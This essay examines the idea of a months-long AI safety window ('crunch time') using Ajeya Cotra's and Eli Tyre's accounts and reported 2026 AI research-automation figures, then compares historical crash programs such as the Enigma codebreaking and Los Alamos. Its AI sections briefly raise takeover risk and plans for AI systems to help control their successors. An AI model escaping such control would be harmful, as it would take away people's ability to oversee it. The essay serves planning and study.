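# What historical crash programs show about months-long AI safety windows

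## What a months-long AI safety window is, and why people look to past crash programs

An AI safety window is the period of months between when AI systems take over most AI research and when they become too powerful for people to control. Neither had happened by late 2026. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, whether through human misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. Some researchers in the field, who also call the window "crunch time", expect much of the important safety work to happen during it, because only then will they have very capable systems to study and a large supply of AI labor to help study them.

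Nobody has been through such a period, so there is no direct evidence of what people could get done in one. There is, however, a record of crash programs, which are organized efforts to reach a technical or institutional goal by a much shorter deadline than usual and at much higher cost. Writers on AI already draw on that record. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US national output, than the Manhattan Project (which built the atomic bomb) and the Apollo moon program combined. That comparison covers budgets but doesn't show what a well-funded effort can finish in a year, which anyone planning for the window would want to know.

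### Cotra's account

Ajeya Cotra explained the idea at length in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. She was then a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and had led its technical AI safety grants in 2024.

Her account starts with an alarm, when the public learns that AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading AI company, perhaps at all of them. The progress people had expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might now arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. The AI systems that exist at that point may not be especially dangerous, but their makers may be about to move very quickly to ones that could take over the world.

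Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could produce such speed. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. Software matters most in the near term, because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion if the loop compresses years of advances into months or less.

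Cotra talks about a window of six, twelve or eighteen months before "radical superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, and repeatedly uses the twelve-month figure. She does not derive these numbers from a model, and at one point she extends the range to two years or even six, so they are best read as a working range from someone who has thought about the question for years. Chan and colleagues calculate a similar timescale. Using central estimates of how research effort pays off in AI, they find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, though this relies on the large assumption that no other bottleneck would appear.

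Cotra sets a firmer minimum. Her plan needs a window that people can notice as they approach it and that lasts at least six months or a year without any deliberate slowdown. If an AI system crossed some threshold of generality and became superintelligent within days or weeks, nobody would have time to put it to use.

The plan itself is to redirect AI labor. By default, she expects, nearly all of it would go into making better AI and more chips. She wants as much of it as possible to go into work that protects people from the next generations of AI, and she names several kinds:

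- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems honest, steerable and motivated to help people, and which she treats as the foundation for the rest, since each generation of systems would help to align and control the one after it;
- finding and patching software flaws in power grids, weapons systems and the like before attackers find them;
- defenses against engineered disease, such as faster detection of new pathogens, faster countermeasures and more protective equipment;
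- tools that help people reason together, negotiate and settle on compromises, which she admits is the more speculative end of the list.

More than 80 percent of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's grant money went to human salaries at the time. Cotra thought that in a few years most of it might have to go to buying or renting AI labor, and she and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, discussed whether the organization should hold back billions of dollars for that time. She also wanted some work done well beforehand, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, because stockpiles take a long time to build and AI systems that are good at research may have no great advantage in building them.

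Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe similar safety plans, in which AI systems do a growing part of the safety work, though some are more explicit than others about expecting a distinct crunch time. She gave several reasons why the plan might fail. The most likely, in her view, is that the companies never make the switch on a large scale.

She says twelve months is "just not enough time." She hopes for a pause at the brink of the intelligence explosion, and given a clear warning, she would vote to stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more. AI would advance slowly throughout, because a long halt followed by a sudden restart would end in a jump. Her proposal to redirect AI labor is about how to use whatever time people get. A company could redirect only some of its AI labor, since it can devote any share to building better AI, from all of it to none.

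### An earlier version: "final crunch time"

The idea predates current AI systems. Eli Tyre's *how do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021) appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Tyre had sometimes heard the claim that most of the alignment work anyone ever does will happen in the last few years before the deadline. He argued that, if this was true, the main job in 2021 was to equip the people who would be working at the end. He defined "final crunch time" as a last stretch of a few months to a few years, and used "crunch time" for the whole century. The distinction did not last, and Cotra and Wiblin use "crunch time" to mean the short period.

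Tyre's suggestions, which he labeled a first draft, are mostly about people. He said alignment researchers should secure access to the most advanced systems and a way to get their results into those systems. They should study now whatever they would regret not knowing later, and expect their work to shift from abstract theory toward tinkering with powerful systems that fail in informative ways. He also proposed that they rehearse by spending a week or a month each year putting research output above everything else. He suggested experimenting to find out how much rest produces the most work, because he expected everyone to be tempted to rest too little in an emergency.

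In reply to the post, one reader described "fire drills" that colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, had discussed but never run, in which staff would spend a day or a week acting as if a breakthrough had just been announced. Another asked who would declare crunch time, and on what evidence, and worried that people would spend much of the available time arguing about it. A third drew a comparison with the crash program for Covid-19 vaccines, suggesting that many outsiders might join alignment work at the last minute, just as BioNTech had been working on cancer before it developed a vaccine.

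The imagined workforce changed between 2021 and 2025. Tyre pictured a few hundred people working under terrible pressure and adopting new AI tools every month or so. Cotra pictured AI doing most of the labor, with people deciding what it works on.

### How near the window was in late 2026

The newest company figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. OpenAI estimated that its agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, as Infobae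 reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

*AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, and worked fully autonomously in no area it measured. An outside check followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). It attributed most of the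 speedup to AI, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, as METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

So people still ran the research, and the window had not opened in Cotra's sense. Its opening may still be hard to date. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that the company based this on what it expected of future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model fell short. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"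 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written in November, METR could conclude only that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then. Four months of doubt about the starting date is a large part of a window that may last six months.

### Past cases as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new one to base expectations on. A builder who wants to know how long a bridge will take can add up the time planned for each task, or look up how long the last fifty comparable bridges took. Those fifty bridges are the reference class, and an estimate based on them is usually longer than one based on the plan.

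The conclusion depends on which past cases count as "comparable". Cotra's interview includes an example from a related dispute over how much AI will speed up economic growth. People who expect little change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when electricity, television and the computer all arrived while growth in the richest economies stayed near 2 percent a year. People who expect an explosion look at the last 10,000 years, over which the growth rate rose, from perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC. The two sides have explained their reasoning to each other at length and still disagree by a factor of a thousand or so.

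People tend to conflate two questions about crash programs, which are what an organization can do in a matter of months and how often such efforts succeed. One well-documented case is enough to answer the first, at least for the conditions under which it took place. If a laboratory solved a certain kind of problem in a year, then a year can be enough. Answering the second requires a count of everyone who tried. Neither a single case nor a list of famous ones provides that count, because people forget many failures or never record them, which leads to survivorship bias (judging from the successes alone).

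The eight cases below are famous, so they mainly show what is possible. Each day count runs from the first date to the second.

| Case | Start | End | Days | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Enigma blackout | 1 February 1942: U-boats in the Atlantic adopt a four-rotor cipher machine | 13 December 1942: British codebreakers get back into the traffic | 315 | Readable U-boat messages |
| Los Alamos after July 1944 | 17 July 1944: project leaders abandon the plutonium gun | 16 July 1945: Trinity test | 364 | A tested implosion bomb |
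| Operation Warp Speed | 15 May 2020: US government announces the program | 11 December 2020: US regulator authorizes a first vaccine | 210 | A Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use |
| Macondo oil well | 20 April 2010: blowout | 15 July 2010: engineers stop the flow | 86 | A capped well |
| Guinea Ebola trial | 23 March 2015: trial begins | 31 July 2015: investigators publish interim results | 130 | Evidence that a vaccine protects people |
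| Polio vaccine | 12 April 1955: US government licenses the vaccine | 7 May 1955: Surgeon General suspends vaccination | 25 | A vaccine in national use, then a halt |
| Swine flu program | 24 March 1976: President Ford announces it | 16 December 1976: US government suspends it | 267 | More than 40 million vaccinations |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | 16 October 1962: President Kennedy learns of the missiles | 28 October 1962: Khrushchev agrees to remove them | 12 | A negotiated withdrawal |

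Four of the eight programs (Enigma, Los Alamos, Warp Speed and swine flu) fall within Cotra's range of six to eighteen months. The other four lasted less than five months. Officials halted two of the eight, so a program can meet its dates and still go wrong.

The lengths also depend on the starting date chosen. Los Alamos took 364 days from when its leaders gave up on one design, but the laboratory had opened in the spring of 1943, and the Army had set up the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942. Several of the other windows were also part of much longer efforts. Polish mathematicians first broke a German military Enigma in 1932, nearly ten years before the blackout. The Ebola vaccine on trial in Guinea had protected monkeys in a study published in 2005. Researchers had worked for decades on messenger RNA, the basis of the first Covid-19 vaccine authorized in the US. Jonas Salk's polio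 vaccine had already gone through a year-long field trial when the 25 days began. Macondo comes closest to starting from nothing, since the companies had no proven equipment ready to contain a blowout at that depth, but the engineers who capped the well could still draw on the rest of the offshore industry.

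## Earlier work and machines in wartime codebreaking

When British codebreakers lost the Atlantic U-boat key in February 1942, they already knew how to break the cipher machine that used it. Their methods went back to 1932, and a factory was building the equipment they needed. But for ten months they lacked a particular German codebook and enough machine time. Their case shows that people can do much of the work for a fast result in advance, and that a small missing piece can still delay the result.

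### The machine and its daily deadline

Enigma was an electrical cipher machine about the size of a typewriter. When a German operator pressed a key, current ran through a set of wired wheels, called rotors, and lit a lamp under a different letter. An assistant wrote that letter down to be sent by radio. Each keypress also turned at least one rotor, which changed the circuit. *Enigma*, Copeland's scholarly account of the codebreaking, gives the example of an operator who presses O eight times and gets QMPWAJYR. If O became Q at a given setting, then Q became O at the same setting, so a recipient with an identically set-up machine could type in the cipher and read the original from the lamps.

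The military version also had a plugboard, whose cables swapped pairs of letters before the current entered the rotors and again after it left them. Operators read the daily key from a printed table, which listed the rotors to use, their order, their ring positions and the cable connections. Copeland puts the number of possible set-ups at more than a thousand million million, so an enemy who captured a machine still could not read the messages without the key.

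Codebreakers therefore faced a new deadline every day. If they found Monday's key on Thursday, they could read Monday's messages, but by then the Germans might have carried out the orders in them, and the codebreakers would still not know Tuesday's key.

### What the Poles handed over

Polish codebreakers first tried to read Enigma in 1928 and failed. Their bureau then set up a cryptology course for mathematics students in Poznań, and in September 1932 it hired three of the course's graduates. One of them, Marian Rejewski, began working on Enigma that autumn.

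In *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski describes treating each part of the machine as a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of the 26 letters. German operators began every message by enciphering a three-letter starting position twice. With about sixty messages from one day, Rejewski could work out from this repetition how the machine had scrambled the alphabet at six successive keypresses. That gave him six equations with four unknowns: the plugboard, the fixed wiring between the plugboard and the rotors, the right-hand rotor, and everything to the left of it.

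French intelligence supplied the key tables for September and October 1932, which listed the plugboard cables and so removed one unknown. The Germans changed the rotor order each quarter, and the two months fell in different quarters, so Rejewski could use the same method on two different rotors. He first assumed that the fixed wiring followed the order of the keyboard, as it did in a commercial Enigma the bureau had bought. This mistake nearly ended the project. Then he guessed that the military machine used alphabetical order, and the equations worked. Dillwyn Knox, the leading British codebreaker on Enigma, never made that guess.

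By early 1938 the Poles were reading about three-quarters of the Enigma messages they intercepted. In September the German army and air force changed how they sent starting positions, and the Polish methods for those services immediately stopped working. Within weeks the Poles had two new methods. One used stacks of perforated paper sheets, each with about a thousand holes. The other used the *bomba*, a motor-driven set of six replica Enigmas that ran through all 17,576 positions of three rotors in about two hours. It stopped at positions that would explain certain repeated letters in the doubled starting groups.

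In December the Germans let operators choose their three rotors from five, which raised the number of possible orders from six to sixty. The Poles worked out the wiring of the new rotors, but they needed at least 36 copies of each for their machines. They also needed 58 more sets of sheets and had made only two. Their method still worked, but without this equipment they could read army and air force messages only about one day in ten.

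On 25 and 26 July 1939, at a meeting near Warsaw, the Poles showed British and French visitors everything they had. A replica Enigma reached London on 16 August, about two weeks before Germany invaded Poland. Copeland judges that without the Poles, the British might not have learned the rotor wiring until they captured machines in Norway in May 1940. By that estimate, the handover saved them as much as ten months. Britain's codebreakers, who gathered at the country house Bletchley Park in September 1939, also had the resources that the Poles lacked, and by January 1940 they had produced two complete sets of perforated sheets. Rejewski wrote that the British found 83 of every 100 daily keys that they and the exiled Poles then recovered together.

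### How the bombe eliminated settings

Knox had warned at the Warsaw meeting that the Germans could stop doubling the starting position at any moment, which would make both the sheets and the bomba useless. They stopped on most networks in May 1940. By then Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, had designed a machine called the bombe that could attack the text of the message itself.

He needed a crib, a stretch of German that the codebreakers expected in a message. Weather stations often opened their messages with the same words, and one station reported every evening that its beacons were lit as ordered. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so the codebreakers could slide a crib along the intercepted text and discard any placement where a letter lined up with itself. Finding good cribs took people who had already read a great deal of traffic. Copeland calls the months of breaking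 keys by hand, from January 1940, an essential preliminary to the bombe's success. They were a serial step, one that had to finish before the next could start.

The plugboard was the main obstacle, because its cables hid which letters had really entered the rotors. Turing looked for loops in the crib, since a loop imposes a condition on the rotors however the cables run. Turing (1999), in *Turing’s Treatise on Enigma*, a manual he wrote in 1940 and editors later retyped, illustrates the wiring with a toy alphabet of six letters. Part of that example is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the crib pairs three letters in a loop, and the codebreakers are testing one rotor setting, which fixes how the rotors swap letters at each position:

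| Position | Letters the crib pairs | Swaps made by the rotors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and E | A–F, B–D, C–E |
| 2 | E and F | A–C, B–E, D–F |
| 3 | F and C | A–D, B–E, C–F |

Call the letter at the other end of E's cable "E's partner" (or E itself, if it has no cable). The rotors at position 2 must turn E's partner into F's partner. Position 3 must turn F's partner into C's, and position 1 must turn C's back into E's. Nobody knows E's partner, so the codebreakers try all six possibilities:

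| Guess for E's partner | F's partner | C's partner | E's partner again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | F | A | Survives |
| B | E | B | D | Contradiction |
| C | A | D | B | Contradiction |
| D | F | C | E | Contradiction |
| E | B | E | C | Contradiction |
| F | D | A | F | Survives |

The bombe did this electrically. Engineers wired replica Enigmas end to end, one chain for each loop, and a motor drove them through every rotor position. The machine stopped only when every chain returned the letter that had gone in. With three or more loops, a wrong rotor setting nearly always contradicted all 26 guesses, one for each letter of the alphabet, and the bombe moved on to the next setting.

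Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, saw that the codebreakers could learn more from the same crib. A cable joins two letters in both directions, so if E's partner is F, F's partner must be E. In the table, guessing F for E makes D the partner of F, which is impossible. Guessing A pairs E with A and C with F, with no conflict. A is the only guess left, so the codebreakers have recovered two cables as well as a possible rotor setting.

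Welchman's diagonal board built this rule into the machine. It was a grid with one contact for each possible pairing, and a wire joined each contact to the one for the same two letters in reverse order. When current was fed in at one guess, it spread to every pairing that followed from that guess. At a wrong rotor setting, it usually reached all 26 contacts for the chosen letter. If it failed to reach one, relays stopped the motor, because that pairing might be correct. The bombe could now test all 26 guesses at once and work from shorter cribs.

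Electrical engineers had been trying to build a circuit that would test all 26 guesses at once. Turing thought they would probably have managed it with a few more months of experiments, but the mathematical solution came first. He did not blame them, because he and his colleagues had not told the engineers everything they needed to know.

The bombe also produced false stops, which people had to check by hand. Turing estimated their number for each rotor order as 26^(4−*c*) times a factor that shrinks as the crib links more letters, where *c* is the number of loops. With ten linked letters the factor is 0.016, so two loops give about eleven stops and three give fewer than one. He considered more than five stops per order hardly practical. To check a stop, a clerk set up a replica machine and typed in more of the message. The right setting produced German, with some wrong letters where cables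 were still unknown.

The first bombe reached Bletchley on 18 March 1940. Carter writes in *The Turing Bombe* that more than 200 went into service during the war, and likens the operation to an industrial production line that broke some 4,000 messages a day at its peak.

### The letter to Churchill

By the autumn of 1941 the codebreakers had bombes but too few people to do the routine work around them. On 21 October Turing, Welchman and two colleagues bypassed their managers and wrote directly to the prime minister (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004, *Letter to Winston Churchill*). They told him that the punched-card section had stopped working nights for lack of staff, which delayed the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. They said about twenty untrained clerks would let night work resume, and twenty typists would clear a backlog of Middle East messages undecoded since May.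 They also wanted members of the women's naval service to test bombe stops, as officials had promised in July, because skilled codebreakers were doing it themselves.

They had spent months asking through the normal channels. They explained that a very small section with trivial needs finds it hard to convince the authorities that those needs are urgent. Churchill ordered his chief military assistant to give them everything they wanted "on extreme priority". Documents in The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill’s help from Bletchley Park* show that on 18 November, four weeks after the letter, the assistant reported that staff were arriving very rapidly, though not all had come.

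The writers wanted more staff and so had reason to stress the harm, but the twelve-hour figure is specific, and half a day is a large loss on a key that lasts a day. The International Churchill Society (2022) reports that they also complained of a shortage of resources for building bombes. In the letter itself, they described themselves as well supplied with bombes and named the shortage of staff as the main obstacle, though Stuart Milner-Barry, who took the letter to Downing Street, recalled in 1986 that bombes arrived faster afterwards.

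### Ten months without the U-boat key

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor. Bletchley already knew how the rotor was wired, because in December a German operator had sent a message with it in the wrong position and then repeated the message correctly. The new machine was still hard to break because of the amount of searching it required.

Turing's 1940 manual gives 25 minutes as a plausible running time for one rotor order, and a later bombe could usually test three orders at once. The navy chose three rotors from eight, which allows 336 orders, so a complete search on one bombe would have taken about 47 hours. The fourth rotor stayed still during a message, but the operator could set it to any of 26 positions. Testing all 26 would have raised the search time to about seven weeks, but the key changed daily. Bletchley had far too few bombes to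 split up the work, and also needed them for army and air force keys.

The codebreakers had also lost their best cribs. U-boats used a codebook to shorten their weather reports before enciphering them, and German stations then broadcast the same weather in a cipher that Bletchley could read. With the codebook, the codebreakers could work out from these broadcasts what a U-boat had enciphered. The Germans replaced the codebook on 20 January 1942. Between February and December, Bletchley found the keys for only three days of U-boat traffic.

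On 30 October British warships forced the submarine U-559 to the surface in the eastern Mediterranean. Three men from the destroyer HMS *Petard* got papers out of it before it sank, and two of them, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned. The papers, which included the new weather codebook, reached Bletchley on 24 November. On 13 December the codebreakers found that U-boats sent weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position that made the new machine behave like the old one, so the existing bombes could solve those reports. Other messages sent the same day as a report used the same settings for the first three rotors, so the codebreakers had to try only the 26 positions of the fourth.

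Codebreakers turned the captured papers into a break in nineteen days because the bombes and the people who knew how to use them were already in place. Fast four-rotor bombes, which British and American engineers were developing to solve the problem directly, arrived only in 1943. Without the capture, which was partly luck, the blackout might have lasted much longer.

### What the break was worth

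Submarines sank more than six million tons of Allied and neutral merchant shipping in 1942, against a little over two million in 1941. The blackout alone does not explain the increase. Many of the 1942 losses came in the first half of the year off the American coast, where merchant ships were sailing without convoys. Decrypted messages would have helped less there, because they were most useful when they let the Admiralty steer convoys around waiting U-boats. Germany also had more submarines at sea than in 1941, and its codebreakers were reading much of the cipher that carried Allied convoy orders.

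Shipping losses also did not fall steadily once Bletchley could read U-boat messages again. U-boats sank more than 100 ships in March 1943, when another new weather codebook set the codebreakers back about nine days. The Germans withdrew from the main convoy routes in May, after losing about forty submarines in a month. Long-range aircraft, escort carriers and better radar played a large part in forcing that withdrawal, and historians disagree about how much credit the codebreakers deserve.

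The highest well-known estimate of how much Bletchley shortened the war comes from Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, who had worked there. Copeland quotes his argument that the Allies might have had to delay the 1944 invasion of Normandy until 1946 if codebreaking had not kept U-boats from dominating the Atlantic. This is the source of the common claim of two years. The estimate assumes that the Allies would have found no other way to protect their convoys, and it has to account for the atomic bomb, which the United States had by the summer of 1945. The evidence that Bletchley could break a key quickly is much stronger than the evidence for how much each break helped the Allies.

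That speed depended on methods developed before the deadline and on a success test, an observation that shows quickly and beyond dispute whether the work has succeeded. A clerk typed in the intercepted letters, and if the key was right, readable German appeared at once.

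## Parallel designs and a change of course at Los Alamos, 1944–1945

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb waited much longer than Bletchley's clerks to learn whether their work had succeeded. In July 1944 their laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, abandoned its main design for a plutonium bomb. A year later it tested a replacement that worked on a different principle. A few people had already been working on the replacement when the main design was abandoned, and the US government was also paying for a uranium bomb.

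### Three years of delay and three of spending

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States had a working bomb six and a half years later. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) divides that period by how committed the US government was. The government did nothing serious for about the first half year. From October 1939, a badly run committee oversaw the work and spent about $15 million in three years. British physicists sent over a report on how to build a bomb, but the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to his scientists. They learned of its findings only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had replied.

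In early 1941, a team in California isolated plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb. In the summer of 1942, a small group of theorists under J. Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to review what people knew about the bomb. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, states that there were no large gaps in that knowledge by then. The review also showed how much work was left, and by October the project's leaders had decided to set up a new laboratory.

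The full program began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received high priority for scarce materials. It spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as the committee had in the previous three. Los Alamos had to have a bomb ready by the time the factories had made enough explosive material for one, so it designed the weapon while that material barely existed. According to Hawkins, the laboratory moved from research to development in August 1944, just after it abandoned the plutonium gun.

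### Where the money went

By the end of August 1945 the program had cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. At the peak in June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans. Conditions were bad and many workers left, so Ord estimates that around 500,000 people worked on it at some point. About two thirds of the money and of the labor went into construction. Scientific work took 8 percent of the money, and half of that was spent at Los Alamos.

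| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 26% |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | 24% |
| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 1% |
| Other work at Oak Ridge | 9% |
| Plutonium plant, Hanford | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Materials, heavy water, overhead and aircraft | 12% |

Ord warns that these shares understate how hard the science was. Scientists were cheap to employ, but they were scarce, and other wartime projects such as radar needed them too. The government could build another factory much more easily than it could find a few hundred more good physicists. Los Alamos was short of physicists throughout its last year of work.

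### Why the project paid for several routes

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of an element) that a uranium bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier. Each method of separating the two uses this difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The electromagnetic method sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. In thermal diffusion, the two isotopes drift apart between a hot surface and a cold one. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules collect at the outside.

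Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work on a large enough scale, so the project pursued several at once. Suppose planners have three methods and think each has an even chance of working in time. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. Each method adds less to the chance of success than the one before, with the second adding 25 percentage points and the third 12.5.

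The methods may also share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a problem that would stop all of them, such as a shortage of uranium ore. If each method still has a 50 percent chance of working overall, its chance when that problem doesn't arise is 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The chance that at least one of the three works is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.375³), or about 76 percent. Adding more methods can't raise it above 80 percent.

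| Methods tried | Independent failures | 20% chance of a shared failure | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% | 50% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show that a planner gains more from adding a method that would fail for different reasons than from adding a second version of the same one. Producing plutonium was such a method. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium without any of the Oak Ridge methods. But a severe shortage of uranium would have stopped both kinds of bomb.

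Late in the war, the project's engineers realized that the enrichment plants were more useful together than as competing alternatives, because each method worked best at a different stage. They fed the output of one plant into the next. Thermal diffusion could not produce bomb-grade uranium by itself, but it was efficient for the first stage.

The project tried several methods but still dropped the best one, the centrifuge, after practical problems. After the war, small teams got centrifuges working with fairly minor changes, and the machines proved about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it.

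### Why plutonium could not go in a gun

The simplest bomb design was a gun that used explosives to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium down a barrel at another. Neither piece alone was large enough to sustain a growing chain reaction, but the two together were. Los Alamos had one gun design for uranium and another, "Thin Man", for plutonium.

The pieces of fissile material in a gun-type bomb take roughly a thousandth of a second to come together, which is long by nuclear standards. If a stray neutron starts a chain reaction while they are still coming together, they heat up and blow apart before much of the material has split. Physicists call this predetonation, and it produces a weak explosion or almost none.

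Plutonium from a reactor made predetonation very likely. The bomb needed plutonium-239, but in the reactor some of its atoms absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which often splits on its own, continually releasing stray neutrons. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist whose team had isolated plutonium, warned that this might happen, and measurements on plutonium from a test reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed it. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240 because it behaves chemically just like plutonium-239. Separating the two by weight would have required another huge plant, and they are even closer in weight than the isotopes of uranium.

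On 17 July 1944 the leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. Plutonium-240 would have ruined a second gun design too. They needed a way to bring the material together much faster, or else the plutonium plant at Hanford, which took a fifth of the project's money, would contribute nothing to the war. Ord suggests it may have been lucky that people didn't foresee the problem clearly, because if they had, the project might have given up on plutonium.

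### What implosion required

The alternative was implosion. Explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from all sides until it is dense enough to sustain the chain reaction. This is much faster than a gun, but the squeeze has to be almost perfectly even. The laboratory had to solve several problems at once:

- explosive lenses, which are charges shaped to turn many spreading blasts into a single wave moving inward;
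- electric detonators that would set off all the charges at almost exactly the same moment, which commercial ones were not accurate enough to do;
- an initiator, a small device at the center that would release neutrons when the plutonium was squeezed;
- diagnostics, or ways of seeing what happened inside a metal ball during an explosion that lasted millionths of a second.

*Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of Hawkins's history, describes five diagnostic methods that Los Alamos developed side by side. One group tried to follow test implosions with X-rays and a grid of small radiation counters. Another used a betatron, a source of very penetrating rays, borrowed from the University of Illinois. A third put a strong radioactive source inside a metal ball and measured how much radiation escaped as the ball imploded. Two more groups timed the metal's movement, one with magnetic signals and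 the other with electrical contacts.

The X-ray counters never worked well. The laboratory dropped them in March 1945, when it was clear that the betatron could supply much the same information and that the staff were too valuable to keep on the problem. By June the betatron group had data good enough to correct the constants in the theory of the bomb. The laboratory could also check the methods against one another, and the magnetic results suggested that much of the scatter in the betatron's measurements came from uneven explosives.

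### How the laboratory changed course

Los Alamos was already working on implosion before July 1944. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, Seth Neddermeyer had been running small implosion tests for some time with little attention. William Parsons, who led the ordnance work, had given them low priority because the gun seemed so simple. The mathematician John von Neumann visited late in 1943 and argued that a faster, more violent squeeze would be more even and need less material. Oppenheimer took this up and gave the work to George Kistiakowsky, an explosives chemist. By August 1944 the laboratory could X-ray small implosions and measure the speed of the collapsing metal.

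Oppenheimer built on the early implosion work, reorganizing the laboratory around it within weeks. Robert Bacher led the new G Division (for "gadget", the bomb's code name), which would study implosion and design the core. Kistiakowsky ran X Division, which developed the explosives. Hans Bethe continued to lead the theorists, and Parsons concentrated on building and delivering complete bombs. G Division needed a new laboratory building and new firing sites, but most of its work was well under way by the start of October. Scientists could also discuss their results with colleagues in other divisions, while security rules restricted such discussions elsewhere in the project.

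On 7 August, Groves gave the Army's chief of staff a new timetable, promising a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and small implosion bombs between April and June if experiments went well. The gun still suited uranium, which emits far fewer stray neutrons than plutonium. Los Alamos could therefore put a great deal of effort into implosion, a doubtful design, without making the whole program depend on it. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, but in the summer of 1944 it was the only route anyone could count on.

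Staff and supplies were a constant problem. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*, secrecy rules slowed purchasing, and the academic scientists had little experience with logistics. That autumn the leaders moved scientists to Los Alamos from the project's other laboratories, hired every civilian machinist they could find and added technically trained soldiers. They also brought in an experienced industrial engineer and arranged for a rocket team at the California Institute of Technology to help with parts and testing.

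The laboratory then narrowed its options, freezing the uranium design in February 1945 and approving an implosion design in March. It chose a simple core, a nearly solid ball of plutonium proposed by the theorist Robert Christy. A hollow shell was expected to use the plutonium more efficiently but might have collapsed unevenly. A three-person committee, including Bacher and Kistiakowsky, pushed the remaining work forward. The initiator group had until 1 May to decide whether its device was feasible. The group reported that day that it was, and had a finished unit in early June.

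More effort at Los Alamos could not bring every date forward. The laboratory had too little plutonium to achieve a self-sustaining reaction until April 1945, and large quantities began to arrive only in May. Shortly before that, chemists and metallurgists had worked out how to process the metal. The final steps had to wait for the plutonium, but the designers had arranged their other work so that little remained to be done once it came.

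### The Trinity test

The designers trusted the uranium gun enough to use it without a full test, but they did not trust implosion and scheduled a test of it, code-named Trinity, for 4 July 1945. The test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, and its success was immediately obvious. The explosion equalled about 20,000 tons of TNT. The laboratory had expected 1,000 tons in the autumn of 1944, and Bethe's theorists had hoped for about 5,000 the following spring. The theory was good enough to design a working bomb, but even the later forecast was too low by a factor of about four.

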